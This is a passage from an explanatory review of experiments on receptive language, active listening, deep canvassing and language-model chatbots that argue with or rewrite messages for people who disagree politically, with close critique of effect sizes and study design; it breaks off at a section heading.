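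The researchers interpret indirect accommodation as a sign that recipients had engaged with the other side's ideas. Recipients probably did more than parrot phrases, but some of the accommodation has a simpler explanation. A writer who concedes a point leaves the recipient less to contradict, so the reply will contain fewer negations even if the recipient's state of mind hasn't changed. People were randomly assigned to training, but the use of any particular feature was not random, and the researchers could not calculate a separate indirect score for each person to check whether higher scores were associated with more goodwill.

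### Whether goodwill reaches the other side as a group

Recipients also rated the writer, and then typical people with the writer's politics, on 1-to-5 scales for how trustworthy, reasonable and likeable they seemed and how much the recipient would want to interact with them. The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,787 new recipients who gave their ratings without writing a reply first, to rule out the possibility that writing something nice to an opponent makes people like them more.

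| Who recipients rated | After an untrained writer | After a trained writer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The writer (first experiment) | 2.52 | 3.07 | 0.55 |
| People with the writer's politics (first experiment) | 2.17 | 2.25 | 0.08 |
| The writer (replication) | 2.74 | 3.28 | 0.54 |
| People with the writer's politics (replication) | 2.26 | 2.34 | 0.08 |

A couple of minutes' training raised recipients' goodwill toward the writer by about half a point, and replying made no noticeable difference. Affective polarisation barely changed, since opinions of the other side as a whole rose by less than a tenth of a point. In the replication, this group effect was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.086), but it was when the researchers pooled both experiments (p = 0.008). The effect seems real but tiny, and the average opinion of the other side remained well below the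 middle of the scale. Most recipients probably saw the trained writer as an unusually pleasant member of the other side.

A further experiment tested whether the training also affected people who only read the exchanges. Each of 2,337 observers read two exchanges that began with the same opening statement, one by a writer who had received the training and one by a writer who had not. The observers shared the writer's politics and rated the recipient, an opponent who had never heard of the training. They rated recipients 0.09 standard deviations higher when the writer had been trained, and rated the recipient's political group 0.03 standard deviations higher.

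Both differences are statistically significant but very small. The researchers treat them as evidence that the benefits of receptiveness last over several rounds of conversation. However, observers also read the trained writer's message, and a friendly exchange may make everyone in it look better. Some of the 0.09 could come directly from the trained writer and not from any improvement in how the recipient wrote.

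The same data offer some clues about which parts of the recipe produce the goodwill. The researchers used mediation analysis, which splits the effect of training into portions that run through different features of the message:

total effect = Σⱼ aⱼbⱼ + remainder

Here aⱼ is how much the training changed the use of feature j, and bⱼ is how much readers' ratings differ between messages that differ only in feature j. For agreement, the product is 0.149 points out of a total of about 0.54, or 27%. Acknowledgement accounted for another 12.5%, fewer negative emotion words for 11%, and fewer negations for 9%. Hedging accounted for only 1%, either because the training did little to increase it or because it hardly affected readers' ratings.

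The a's in this equation come from a randomised comparison, but the b's do not. Writers who found something to agree with may have been warmer or more moderate, and readers may have responded to that. The researchers call the analysis exploratory and suggest that agreement helps by correcting opponents' exaggerated sense of how far apart they are. If they are right, readers were learning about the writer's opinions as well as enjoying the writer's manner, and the technique would help a writer less if they had less in common with their readers.

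The researchers did not measure policy views in any of the three experiments. All their outcomes were ratings or text, and they note that people in a spoken conversation might react badly to receptiveness that seems insincere.

### Receptive writers against persuasive ones

The control groups in the experiments so far wrote however they liked, and many of those writers may not have been seriously trying to persuade anyone. In *Beyond persuasion*, Minson, Hagmann and Luo instead randomly assigned supporters of the COVID-19 vaccines either to training in receptiveness or to instructions to be as persuasive as possible. People who were hesitant about the vaccines then judged what the supporters wrote.

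Each experiment was more lifelike than the last. In the first, vaccine-hesitant people read messages written in reply to someone else. In the second, they gave their own reasons for hesitating and received a supporter's reply. In the third, pairs talked live for 15 minutes. All the supporters had instructions to persuade, and one group also had receptiveness training. A third group of hesitant people only imagined a conversation. The live experiment isolates the effect of the training better than the first two, in which the two groups of writers differed in their goal as well as their technique.

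Hesitant people saw the trained supporters as more reasonable and trustworthy, and were more interested in learning those supporters' views on other topics. The trained supporters also thought better of their untrained counterparts. In the second experiment, a mediation analysis linked the better ratings to the receptive language in the messages, but this result calls for caution because the experiment did not randomise the language itself.

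The trained supporters were not measurably less persuasive than those told only to persuade, and they had a better relationship with the other person. This is encouraging for anyone who fears that a receptive manner weakens a case, though failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than showing that any difference must be small. The result is also no evidence that receptiveness changed people's views. Minson and colleagues compare the groups without stating whether hesitant people became any less hesitant, so both groups may have failed to persuade anyone.

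Their fourth experiment measured people's willingness to have such a conversation. Participants answered before learning about receptiveness, again after learning about it, and then assuming the other person had learned about it too. Willingness to discuss vaccines was 50% higher when participants assumed both sides had learned about receptiveness. However, nobody had to go through with the conversation. The same people also answered all three times and learned the technique's purpose during the survey, so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

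An inaccurate summary of an opponent's view may be worse than no summary. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, drawing on the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, advises critics to restate a position so fairly that its owner would find no fault with the summary before they attack it. Younis (2026), in *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success*, tested how much fairness matters. Participants read six short arguments between two people about which of two charities deserved a donation. The first speaker gave two reasons for one charity. The second speaker restated those reasons accurately, distorted them or ignored them, and then argued for the other charity in the same way in all three conditions. The accurate and distorted versions had the same number of words.

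A distorted restatement made the second speaker seem less trustworthy and less reasonable. Younis had also predicted that an accurate restatement would earn more trust than none, but the abstract reports only the effect of distortion. This suggests that accuracy is the first thing to get right when learning H.E.A.R. It does not show that opening with "What I think you are saying is…" wins people over better than the counter-argument alone.

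A third experiment in the series measured persuasion through attitudes and intended behaviour. The abstract doesn't mention an effect on either, so the clear findings concern the speaker's reputation, not persuasion. The earlier research that Younis reviews is mixed. In one experiment, a political candidate who misrepresented a rival gained support among people to whom the election mattered little personally, but the tactic made no difference among those to whom it mattered more. In other studies, readers agreed less with speakers who distorted an opponent's argument.

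Younis chose charities because people are fairly willing to change their minds about them, and because the subject avoids party politics. The participants were also bystanders, who have to notice that an argument has been misrepresented. The person who made the argument knows this for certain, and may well be angrier than the participants were.

### Speaking instead of writing

Most of these experiments took place in writing, where a careful person can choose every word. In *Spoken disagreement is more constructive than written disagreement*, Burint Bevis, Juliana Schroeder and Yeomans compared speech with writing. They randomly assigned pairs to speak or write about topics ranging from drug legalisation to reparations for slavery. In total, 1,576 people had 1,842 conversations, and another 1,432 people observed the conversations.

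In the first experiment, with 292 participants, people who spoke to each other felt they understood each other better than people who wrote, by 0.48 standard deviations, and reported 0.41 standard deviations less conflict. Adding video to audio did not help, and slightly reduced the sense of understanding, perhaps because of poor picture quality.

Across the next three experiments, with 1,194 participants, speech improved understanding by 0.38 standard deviations. It reduced conflict by 0.16, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the three experiments when each was analyzed separately. One experiment also varied whether partners had a single exchange or several. Extra exchanges made no detectable difference to understanding, so the benefit of speech probably does not come from having more chances to reply.

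Policy views do seem to have moved in this experiment. Partners' attitudes were more aligned after spoken conversations than after written ones. The gap between two people's attitudes can shrink because one of them gives way or because both move towards the middle. Since participants were randomly assigned to speak or write, the difference can be attributed to speaking, but the part that receptiveness played in it is much harder to establish.

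People used more receptive language when they spoke, and the researchers found that this partly explained why spoken disagreements went better. But they randomised only the medium, not the language. Warmth, hesitation or humour in a voice could make partners both talk more receptively and think better of each other. In that case, the receptive words would not have caused the better outcome. An experiment that also randomly trained some of the speakers in H.E.A.R. would test this much better.

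Receptive language was more strongly associated with good outcomes in writing than in speech. The researchers conclude that people use less of it in writing, where it may do the most good. They also found that 84% of people would rather write than speak when they expect disagreement. Many people who choose a carefully worded email over a phone call to avoid an argument may be more likely to avoid one by calling.

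### A language model as go-between

People who have learned the recipe are least likely to remember it in the middle of an argument, when they need it. A language model can supply the wording then. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, using GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, with 1,574 people in October 2022.

Researchers paired Americans who disagreed about gun regulation and had them chat online. In one of two conditions, one partner had a software assistant. The assistant held back that person's first message longer than four words, and their message at every second turn after that, and offered three other versions. One restated the partner's point, one affirmed that it was legitimate to hold such a view, and one was simply more polite. The person could send any of these, edit them or keep the original.

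People accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions. The messages they sent contained more hedges, agreement, acknowledgement and positive emotion than their first drafts. To check whether the assistant had changed the substance, the researchers sorted messages into topics, such as background checks and school safety, and found that the rewritten messages covered the same topics as the originals. This check is fairly loose, because a rewrite can stay on topic while making the writer's position much weaker. For example, "Ban them all" could become "I see why you value your guns, but perhaps we need some limits" and still be about gun control.

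People whose partner had an assistant reported better conversations, on questions such as whether they "felt heard and understood" by their partner. Both people in the chat also became more willing to respect their opponents' right to hold and argue for their views, which the researchers call democratic reciprocity. This differs from liking the other side, but like affective polarisation, it concerns opponents in general, not only the partner in the chat.

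Participants' positions on gun regulation did not change. Argyle and colleagues asked the same policy questions before and after the chat, which makes this the most informative result about attitudes among the experiments on wording. They had predicted it and see it as a benefit, since few people want software that quietly changes their politics. But it is some evidence against the theory that receptiveness persuades by lowering people's defences, because participants felt better understood and still kept their views.

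There are reasons not to treat the theory as refuted. Chats averaged only twelve messages, and just 44% of participants were in one that ran to its planned length, so many people saw little of the assistant's work. To account for early departures, the researchers compared assisted chats with unassisted ones of equal length. This comparison is fair if the suggestions did not affect who stayed, and the researchers' tests supported that assumption. Many Americans have also already heard the arguments about gun control, so a receptive opponent with something new to say might be more persuasive.

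Gauri Kambhatla, Matthew Lease and Ashwin Rajadesingan then asked which instructions a model needs to rewrite a message receptively. For *Promoting Constructive Deliberation*, they took about 2,000 short replies from Reddit forums on American politics, climate and Black Lives Matter. In each reply, the writer disagreed with the comment above. GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, rewrote every reply using each of six strategies: hedges, requests to elaborate, common ground, acknowledgement, partial agreement and thanks. The researchers wrote five examples of each strategy for the model to follow. For comparison, GPT-4 also produced a plain paraphrase of each reply and a version for which it was told only to be receptive.

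People judged the versions based on the six strategies to be more receptive than both the originals and the versions produced by the general instruction. Minson has made a similar observation about people. The strategies were less distinct than the researchers had hoped. Rewrites for agreement often began with "I understand your" or "I see your", as did those for acknowledgement, so the model sometimes didn't clearly separate agreeing with a point from only acknowledging it.

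These ratings measured how a reply came across, so they don't show whether anyone's policy views changed. The more toxic replies gained the most from rewriting, which suggests that it might be most useful for them. The researchers had excluded the worst replies because the model could not have softened them without changing their meaning.

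## Experiments with trained listeners and canvassers

A receptive speaker still states an opinion, whereas a good listener can let the other person do most of the talking. Psychologists have tested whether good listening by itself makes people's views less extreme. Political scientists have studied canvassers who combine listening with personal stories to reduce prejudice. Both groups had some success, and campaigners widely believe that listening helps to persuade. But a large experiment published in 2025 separated the two and found that the story worked just as well without the listening.

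### Listening to an opponent

In *Listening to Understand*, Itzchakov, Weinstein and colleagues (2024) divide high-quality, or active, listening into attention, comprehension and good intentions. Listeners with good intentions respect speakers and want to understand them, even when they disagree.

Itzchakov and colleagues report that nobody has found instructions that reliably make people listen better than average, so they rely on confederates (research assistants who play a part). Each new confederate trained for about 15 hours. In the high-quality condition, they kept steady eye contact, held an open posture and summarised the speaker's point at least once, with words such as "I want to make sure I understand". In the moderate condition, they gave little feedback and appeared distracted at least once. Every confederate played both parts, so one person's charm could not favour either condition.

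The first of their four experiments used a video instead of a live conversation. The researchers showed 310 people in Israel a 75-second video of two colleagues who disagreed about hiring someone, and asked them to imagine being the speaker. Depending on the version, the listener was good, moderate or poor. The poor listener frowned and checked her phone. People expected to feel more warmth and connection with the good listener (6.02 on a nine-point scale) than with the moderate (4.96) or poor one (4.48).

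The other three experiments used real ten-minute conversations over Zoom with Israeli students. The students first read about an issue, gave their opinion and wrote a short essay defending it. At a later session they met someone who claimed to hold the opposite view. This person then listened for the rest of the conversation and made no counterarguments. The topics were returning undocumented migrants to Sudan (170 students), COVID-19 vaccination cards (195) and universal basic income (241).

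In the first two experiments, students knew that the listener was a research assistant, and some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The preregistered basic income experiment reduced this problem by having the confederate pose as another student, which no participant suspected.

Perceived attitude change and reduced extremity are different measures. Perceived change is self-reported, such as how far people say the conversation changed their attitude or how similar their view now is to the listener's. Extremity is the distance between a person's rating of the issue and the middle of the scale, which ranges from 0 to 4 on the nine-point scale used here. People rate the issue before and after the conversation. Someone can feel changed without giving a different rating, or the reverse.

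| Measure | Vaccination cards, good listener | Vaccination cards, moderate listener | Basic income, good listener | Basic income, moderate listener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremity before | 2.69 | 2.86 | 2.02 | 2.12 |
| Extremity after | 2.32 | 3.01 | 1.71 | 2.23 |
| "My attitude changed" (1–9) | 2.99 | 2.32 | 2.39 | 1.48 |
| "My attitude is similar to the listener's" (1–5) | 2.26 | 1.93 | 2.63 | 1.82 |

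Students with a good listener became less extreme in both experiments, while those with a moderate listener did not change significantly. The difference between the two groups' changes was 0.52 points for vaccination cards and 0.42 for basic income, or roughly 0.38 and 0.30 standard deviations of students' starting extremity. Students with a good listener also perceived more change in themselves than the other students did, but their average answers were still near the "not at all" end of the scale.

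In the migrants experiment, the researchers recorded only perceived similarity, which was 2.46 out of 5 with a good listener and 1.73 with a moderate one. They did not ask participants to rate the policy a second time, so their only experiment on immigration cannot show whether anyone changed position.

Average support for the policies did not differ between the groups, and the researchers conclude that people moderated their views without switching sides. But the average does not reliably show whether people moved towards the listener, because the listener always took the opposite side. If a supporter moves from 8 to 7 and an opponent from 2 to 3, both have moved towards their listener, but the average is still 5. Many of these students probably shifted slightly towards the opposing view, although nobody had argued for it.

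It is less clear whether listening moderates people who have already taken a side. In both experiments, when the researchers divided students by their initial stance, the fall in extremity was statistically significant only among those who had called themselves neutral or ambivalent. But in the basic income experiment, good listening had a much larger effect on students whose initial ratings were extreme than on those whose ratings were mild. Some subgroups were very small (only 29 students opposed vaccination cards), and the researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from them.

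The effect on the relationship was far larger. Students in the basic income experiment rated their willingness to talk to the listener again at 7.46 out of 9 after good listening and 5.39 after moderate listening (d = 1.12). They also thought they had changed a good listener's mind much more than their own had changed (4.87 compared with 2.39), perhaps because some mistook close attention for agreement.

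Students rated these conversations as not very similar to a typical disagreement, with average scores of 1.95 and 2.47 out of 5. The researchers also measured the outcomes only immediately after the conversation, so the moderation might have faded within a week.

### Deep canvassing

Ordinary political canvassing has a poor record. Monbiot (2026), in *Hear This*, a newspaper column in favour of "Radical Listening", cites an analysis by the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman. Their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising in American general elections was zero. They have also produced much of the evidence for deep canvassing, a method that does better.

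A deep canvasser knocks on a voter's door unannounced, asks for their opinion on a policy, and asks what considerations they see on each side. The canvasser shows interest in the answers and does not criticise them, even if they are hostile. The two then exchange stories. The canvasser might describe an immigrant friend and ask about a time when someone showed the voter compassion. The canvasser asks further questions to encourage the voter to say aloud what the stories imply for the policy. After that, the canvasser corrects common misconceptions, explains why they support the policy, and asks whether the conversation has changed the voter's mind. The whole conversation takes about ten minutes.

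In *Durably reducing transphobia*, Broockman and Kalla (2016) tested a version of this in Miami, where the county had recently banned discrimination against transgender people. Canvassers showed voters a video with arguments on both sides and asked them to recall a time when others had judged them for being different. They then encouraged voters to see a parallel with what transgender people experience.

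The researchers recruited 1,825 voters to what looked like an unrelated survey. They randomly assigned half to a visit about transgender people and half to a visit about recycling. The recycling visits let them compare people who answered the door in both groups, since people who answer may differ from people who don't. The researchers surveyed the 501 people who came to the door online for three months.

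People who had talked about transgender issues felt about 10 points warmer towards transgender people on a "feeling thermometer", a standard survey scale for rating groups. For comparison, Americans' warmth towards gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The greater acceptance lasted at least three months and appeared among both Democrats and Republicans.

Support for the anti-discrimination law did not differ between the two groups in the first two surveys. The researchers suspected that many people in the recycling group did not know the word "transgender", which canvassers had explained to the others, so they added a definition at six weeks. The canvassed group was then 0.36 points more supportive on a scale from −3 to +3. It was still ahead, by 0.40 points, after everyone had watched an advertisement attacking such laws, and by 0.30 points at three months. The last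 two differences were significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts differences in the predicted direction alone.

This result was welcome because *Science* had retracted an article by other researchers about canvassing by one of the same organisations. But the conversation included a definition, a video, questions, the voter's own story and a friendly stranger, and Broockman and Kalla acknowledged that they could not tell which part had worked.

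### Removing the stories

In *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation*, Kalla and Broockman (2020) tried to narrow this down with three preregistered experiments involving 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters. The first took place in Tennessee and California before the 2018 midterm elections, when Donald Trump was warning voters about a caravan of migrants approaching the border.

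The researchers randomly assigned voters to a full conversation about unauthorised immigrants, an abbreviated one or a short chat about an unrelated topic. In the abbreviated version, canvassers still asked for the voter's view, corrected misconceptions and argued for more inclusive policies, but canvassers and voters did not exchange stories. Canvassers reached 2,374 people.

Compared with the unrelated chat, the full conversation raised support for inclusive policies by d = 0.11 after a week, 0.06 after a month and 0.08 after three to six months. It reduced prejudice against unauthorised immigrants by 0.07, 0.07 and 0.05 over the same periods, though the last reduction was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The average share of inclusive policies that people strongly supported rose from 29% to 33%.

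The effects were small, but they persisted through a hostile campaign. They are averages over everyone who came to the door, including the roughly 30% who did not complete the full conversation, so the effect on people who took part was probably larger.

The abbreviated conversation had no detectable effect. In a direct comparison, the full version did better by d = 0.06 on policy and 0.05 on prejudice, averaged over the three surveys. The researchers conclude that the non-judgmental exchange of stories produced most of the change.

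That phrase covers several things, and the experiment removed them together. Voters in the abbreviated group did not hear the canvasser's story, tell their own or have anyone listen to it. Their conversations were also much shorter, averaging 5 minutes instead of 11. The comparison therefore gives the combined effect of all these differences:

full − abbreviated = hearing a story + telling one + being listened to + six extra minutes

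Any one of these could explain the whole difference. Canvassers in the abbreviated group may also have listened politely when they asked for people's opinions, so the experiment may have removed only some of the listening.

In one condition of the second experiment, which addressed prejudice against transgender people, canvassers showed a video instead of exchanging stories with voters. In the video, a transgender woman described how a restaurant manager had tried to make her use the men's toilets until other customers intervened. This also reduced prejudice, so voters apparently did not need to tell a story. But the canvassers remained non-judgmental, so the listening could still have helped. The third experiment tested an exchange of stories by telephone and found a smaller effect, d = 0.04.

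The Israeli experiments did not test what listening adds to persuasion, since their listeners never tried to persuade anyone. Such a test would need to compare people who hear a message from a good listener with people who hear the same message from a worse one.

### Separating the listening from the story

Broockman and Kalla made this comparison with Erik Santoro and Roni Porat in *Listen for a change* (Santoro et al., 2025). They arranged video conversations of about ten minutes between 1,485 Americans and trained professional canvassers about whether unauthorised immigrants should qualify for in-state tuition, the lower fees that public universities charge residents of their state.

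The researchers randomised two things independently. One was whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant. The other was whether the canvasser practised high-quality listening, which, according to The Varsity's *Can listening make you more persuasive* (2025), an article in a student newspaper, meant asking open-ended questions, avoiding judgment and showing engagement. Participants therefore received the story with good listening, the story without it, good listening without the story, or neither. With these four groups, the researchers could calculate how much listening strengthened the story:

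added effect = (story with listening − listening only) − (story only − neither)

If a story shifts people's attitudes by 0.2 points whether or not the canvasser listens well, then listening well adds nothing to the story's effect, however much people enjoyed being listened to.

The researchers surveyed participants immediately after the conversation and again five weeks later. The story reduced prejudice and changed policy attitudes, and the change lasted. When canvassers listened well, people thought better of them and gave the issue more thought. They were also less defensive, according to *Does Listening Really Change Minds* (2025), a press release from Porat's university, the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. But listening did not make the canvassers more persuasive, and the story worked just as well without it.

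This result is much more informative than it would be if participants hadn't noticed the listening. They felt less defensive, thought harder and had a higher opinion of the speaker, as theories of persuasion through listening predict, but the listening didn't make the story any more persuasive. Reducing defensiveness may make conversations more pleasant, but defensiveness may not be what stops people from changing their minds. Similarly, in Argyle and colleagues' experiment on gun control, people felt better understood but kept their positions.

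A small benefit could still have escaped detection. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 371 people. Without adjusting for participants' earlier answers, an experiment of that size has an 80% chance of detecting an added effect of about 0.29 standard deviations. Adjusting for earlier answers, as Kalla and Broockman did in 2020, can lower this threshold considerably. But the entire door-to-door conversation about immigration had an effect of only about 0.08, so if listening contributed a few hundredths, that would be very hard to detect. Santoro and colleagues describe their experiment as well powered, and it is strong evidence against the idea that good listening makes a persuasive story much more effective.

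### Whether the two sets of results conflict

The Israeli experiments and the American one measured different kinds of change, so their results may not conflict. Santoro and colleagues tested whether people became more sympathetic to immigrants and more supportive of policies that help them, while Itzchakov and colleagues tested whether people on either side moved towards the middle. Suppose half of a group stands at 3 on a nine-point scale and half at 7, and good listening moves everyone one point towards the centre. The average distance from the midpoint falls from 2 to 1, but average support stays at 5, so a test of persuasion would find no effect.

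Both results could be right if the American sample had enough people on each side. But if most participants opposed in-state tuition, any moderation would have looked like growing support, and the results would be harder to reconcile. Checking the 2025 data to see whether the good listeners' partners became less extreme would help settle this.

It may also matter that the Israeli students heard no counterarguments. A good listener may have helped them notice doubts they already had, while Americans who heard the story had something new to think about. Listening might help people examine their existing beliefs but do little to make someone else's message more persuasive. The best test of this is the American group whose canvassers listened well but told no story, since their conversations were the most like the Israeli ones.

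The topics also differed in how easily people could change their minds. Students' average rating of basic income was close to the midpoint, and almost a third were ambivalent. Immigration, by contrast, is a central issue in American party politics. Itzchakov and colleagues warn that political attitudes might not soften even when speakers feel connected to their listener.

The American experiment also deserves more weight for statistical reasons. The fall in extremity comes from two experiments with samples of 195 and 241 and p-values of 0.01 and 0.03. Small studies often overestimate the effects they detect, because only a large estimate will reach significance. A pure fluke is less likely, since the result appeared in both experiments and the second was preregistered. The comparison with a somewhat distracted listener may also have enlarged the difference. Just over a quarter of it in each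 experiment came from a slight, non-significant rise in extremity among the moderate listeners' partners.

The timing of the surveys does not explain the disagreement, because Santoro and colleagues also measured attitudes straight after the conversation, when a brief benefit from listening could have appeared.

### What defenders of listening can reply

DeMarree (2023), reviewing the research, concludes that good listening makes people's views less extreme, clearer and more nuanced. Someone who still thinks listening persuades could therefore argue that the American researchers looked for the wrong kind of change. A mediator may want these changes in two neighbours who have to reach a settlement. They are less useful to a campaigner, who wants people to move towards one side, and clearer opinions can also be firmer.

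Perhaps the story had also already lowered people's resistance, leaving little for good listening to remove. Kalla and Broockman argue that people see stories as less manipulative than arguments and find them harder to argue against. Good listening might then help more when the speaker offers statistics or a plain argument. The abbreviated canvass seems to count against this explanation, because canvassers asked for people's views and then gave them arguments, with no detectable effect. But that canvass did not compare good listening with ordinary listening. A fairer test would make that comparison using an argument instead of the story.

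Listening may also determine whether a conversation happens. Participants in the American experiment had agreed to a video call, whereas a voter on a doorstep can end the visit at any time. A canvasser who listens well might persuade more people in total because more of them stay to hear the story or agree to a second visit. The Israeli students' much greater willingness to talk again makes this plausible, though none of these experiments followed people into another conversation. The Varsity reports a looser version of the idea, that listening can "create space for eventual attitude shifts". Santoro and colleagues found no sign that listening had made the story more effective five weeks after a single conversation.

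Finally, listening gives a persuader information. If a voter says immigration worries them because of wages, the canvasser can choose a story that addresses wages. Russell Sage Foundation's *Persuasion-Oriented Listening* describes a project by Kalla, Broockman and Porat to test this with canvassers who adapt their appeal to the concerns they hear. If these canvassers are more persuasive, the reason may be a better-chosen message rather than the listening itself. To find out, the researchers could give some canvassers the voter's concerns in advance and see whether they persuade just as well without listening.

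## Experiments that change how a chatbot argues

People who learn H.E.A.R. may also become friendlier or concede more, and researchers cannot easily separate those changes from receptiveness itself. Chatbots are easier to control, because a researcher can rewrite a few lines of instructions to make the same model argue bluntly with one stranger and receptively with the next. So far, these experiments have produced little evidence that a receptive manner makes a chatbot more persuasive. There is better evidence that it improves how people feel about those who disagree with them, though that effect is less certain than it appears from the headline results.

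### One model, several manners

The most direct test comes from *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026), which reports two preregistered experiments with 1,035 Americans. Participants first rated their positions on the war in Ukraine, the budget deficit, gun regulation and energy policy on 11-point scales from very conservative to very liberal. They then defended their most extreme answer in at least three sentences. This text became the first message in a live chat with GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and fast OpenAI model, and participants had to send at least six messages. They all knew they were chatting with an AI.

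Each participant was randomly assigned to one of four chatbots. The unreceptive bot argued against the participant's view, with instructions to use markers of unreceptiveness and avoid the usual markers of receptiveness. The receptive bot also argued against the view, but it hedged, acknowledged the participant's points and avoided negations. The listening bot did the same and added active listening at the end of every message, mainly by asking questions. The control bot asked about people's experiences with firefighters, to account for any improvement in mood from a pleasant chat.

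The first experiment used all four bots with 508 Democrats and Republicans. The second left out the bot that was receptive but did not listen, and its 527 participants were chosen to resemble the American population in age, gender and race. The effect sizes (d) below pool the two experiments, and a positive number favours the listening bot.

| Outcome | Against the control bot | Against the unreceptive bot |
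|---|---|---|
| Fall in issue polarisation | 0.27 | about 0 |
| Warmth towards a person who disagrees (0–100) | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| Opinion of that person's character (1–7) | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Receptiveness of the participant's own messages | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Willingness to talk to a human opponent | not compared | 0.29 |
| Willingness to talk to the same bot again | not compared | 1.35 |

The unreceptive bot reduced issue polarisation by 0.28 against the control, almost exactly as much as the listening bot. People's positions softened because a bot argued with them, and its politeness made little difference. In raw terms, the reduction was roughly 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 5.

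The experiments found hardly any difference between the two bots, but they cannot exclude a modest one. Hruschka and Appel report a gap of −0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.20. Either the estimate or the interval must have the wrong sign, since the interval is centred on +0.04. Whichever is wrong, one bot's manner could have an advantage of up to about 0.2, which would be large compared with the total effect of 0.27.

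The attitude result also depends on pooling the experiments. In the first experiment alone, the four groups did not differ significantly in issue polarisation. Averaged over everyone, including the control group, who talked about firefighters, positions softened by 0.55 points in the first experiment and 0.63 in the second. If positions softened by only about 0.3 points more with the arguing bots than in the control group, the control group must have softened by roughly 0.4 points without hearing any arguments. This is expected when researchers select each person's most extreme answer and then ask again, because an unusually extreme answer tends to be followed by a milder one. Without the control group, the bots would have looked more than twice as effective as they were.

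Feelings followed a different pattern. Participants rated the warmth and character of a person who would disagree with them on the issue, so an improvement means more than liking the chatbot. Some goodwill did reach these human opponents, even though the conversation partner was a chatbot. In the experiments on written replies, goodwill towards a trained writer barely spread to the writer's political side. The chatbot experiments asked about a narrower target, though, such as a person who disagrees about gun regulation rather than Republicans or Democrats in general.

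Participants also wrote more receptively when the bot did, as people do with each other. This effect did not carry over to a new conversation. When participants in the second experiment then responded to another participant's opinion on a different topic, the groups wrote equally receptively.

*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) compares a chatbot that opposed the user's opinion with one that reinforced it and one that gave both sides. People who had talked to the reinforcing bot expressed more agreement in a later online discussion with other people. They had learned a habit of agreeing from a partner who agreed with them, so this result is weak evidence about receptiveness to an opponent. Participants trusted the opposing bot less and thought the communication was worse, but their opinions shifted more. The larger shift is unsurprising because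 only that bot argued steadily against their views, but it again shows that a partner can have an effect without being liked.

### How much of the gap is damage

The largest effect on feelings, 0.55 for warmth, compares the listening bot with the unreceptive one. It could mean that the listening bot made people warmer, that the unreceptive bot made them colder, or some of each. The control group allows a rough split:

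listening − unreceptive = (listening − control) + (control − unreceptive)

0.55 ≈ 0.23 + 0.32

Well over half of the gap in warmth therefore comes from the unreceptive bot reducing warmth. However, effect sizes add up only approximately, and for the character ratings the same sum attributes none of the gap to the unreceptive bot (0.31 ≈ 0.31 + 0). Even so, Hruschka and Appel warn that an unreceptive chatbot could increase polarisation.

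The result for willingness to talk to a human opponent has the same problem, but more severely. The researchers planned to compare only the two bots that argued, so the 0.29 difference could come entirely from the unreceptive bot putting people off political conversation.

The bot that was receptive without listening did worse. Compared with the control, it improved opinions of opponents' character by a non-significant 0.21 and left warmth almost unchanged (−0.01). Warmth was 0.55 higher than with the unreceptive bot, but this difference must come from the unreceptive bot lowering warmth, since the receptive bot didn't raise it above the control. So the evidence that a chatbot can improve feelings comes only from combining receptive wording with questions.

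These experiments don't show that the questions made the difference. The researchers dropped the purely receptive bot from the second experiment because the first had shown no difference between it and the listening bot. Each group in the first experiment had only about 127 people, and the interval around the purely receptive bot's 0.21 runs from −0.03 to 0.46, which includes the listening bot's pooled 0.31. Receptive wording may well be enough by itself, but the experiment was too small to tell.

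The second experiment measured positivity resonance, a psychologists' term for warmth and care that two parties feel they share. On a seven-point scale, the unreceptive bot scored 1.40 points below the average of the three groups and the listening bot 0.69 above it, which puts the firefighter bot about 0.71 above. People enjoyed having their strongest opinion challenged by the listening bot about as much as they enjoyed chatting about firefighters, so enjoyment cannot explain why the listening bot improved feelings about opponents more than the firefighter bot did. Hearing a reasonable version of the opposing case may have helped improve those feelings.

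The experiment did not include a bot that argues in its ordinary manner, a comparison that would matter to anyone building a chatbot. Few companies would release anything like the unreceptive bot, whose instructions ruled out ordinary courtesies. That bot may be the fairer comparison if the alternative to a receptive chatbot is a quarrel on social media. But the gain from making an ordinary assistant more receptive is probably smaller than 0.55, and this experiment did not measure it.

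### Humility as the explanation

People who had talked to the listening bot also showed more intellectual humility about the issue (d = 0.26). For example, they agreed more that they were "open to new information" that might change their view. Hruschka and Appel argue that this humility in turn reduced issue polarisation, which seems odd at first because the listening bot reduced issue polarisation no more than the unreceptive bot did.

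The numbers make it less odd, but also less important. In the second experiment, the listening bot raised humility by 0.14 points relative to the average of the three groups. Each extra point of humility went with 0.29 points less issue polarisation. The part of the effect that runs through humility is the product:

0.14 × 0.29 ≈ 0.04

For the unreceptive bot, which lowered humility by 0.11, the product is about −0.03. The listening bot's advantage through humility is therefore 0.07 points on a five-point range, far too small for these experiments to detect in the overall comparison. The advantage may be real but hidden by noise, or the unreceptive bot may have offset it in some other way, such as by arguing more forcefully.

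A simpler possibility is that the softening of people's views produced the humility, in which case the calculation above has cause and effect reversed. People were randomly assigned to a bot but not to a level of humility, and the survey measured humility and final position at the same time. Someone whose view has just softened has good reason to say that they are open to changing it. If humility made people more receptive to arguments, one would expect the arguing bots' advantage over the firefighter bot to be larger among people who were humbler before the chat. Those people did soften slightly more than others, but the advantage was not detectably larger among them.

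### An adversarial bot that did no harm

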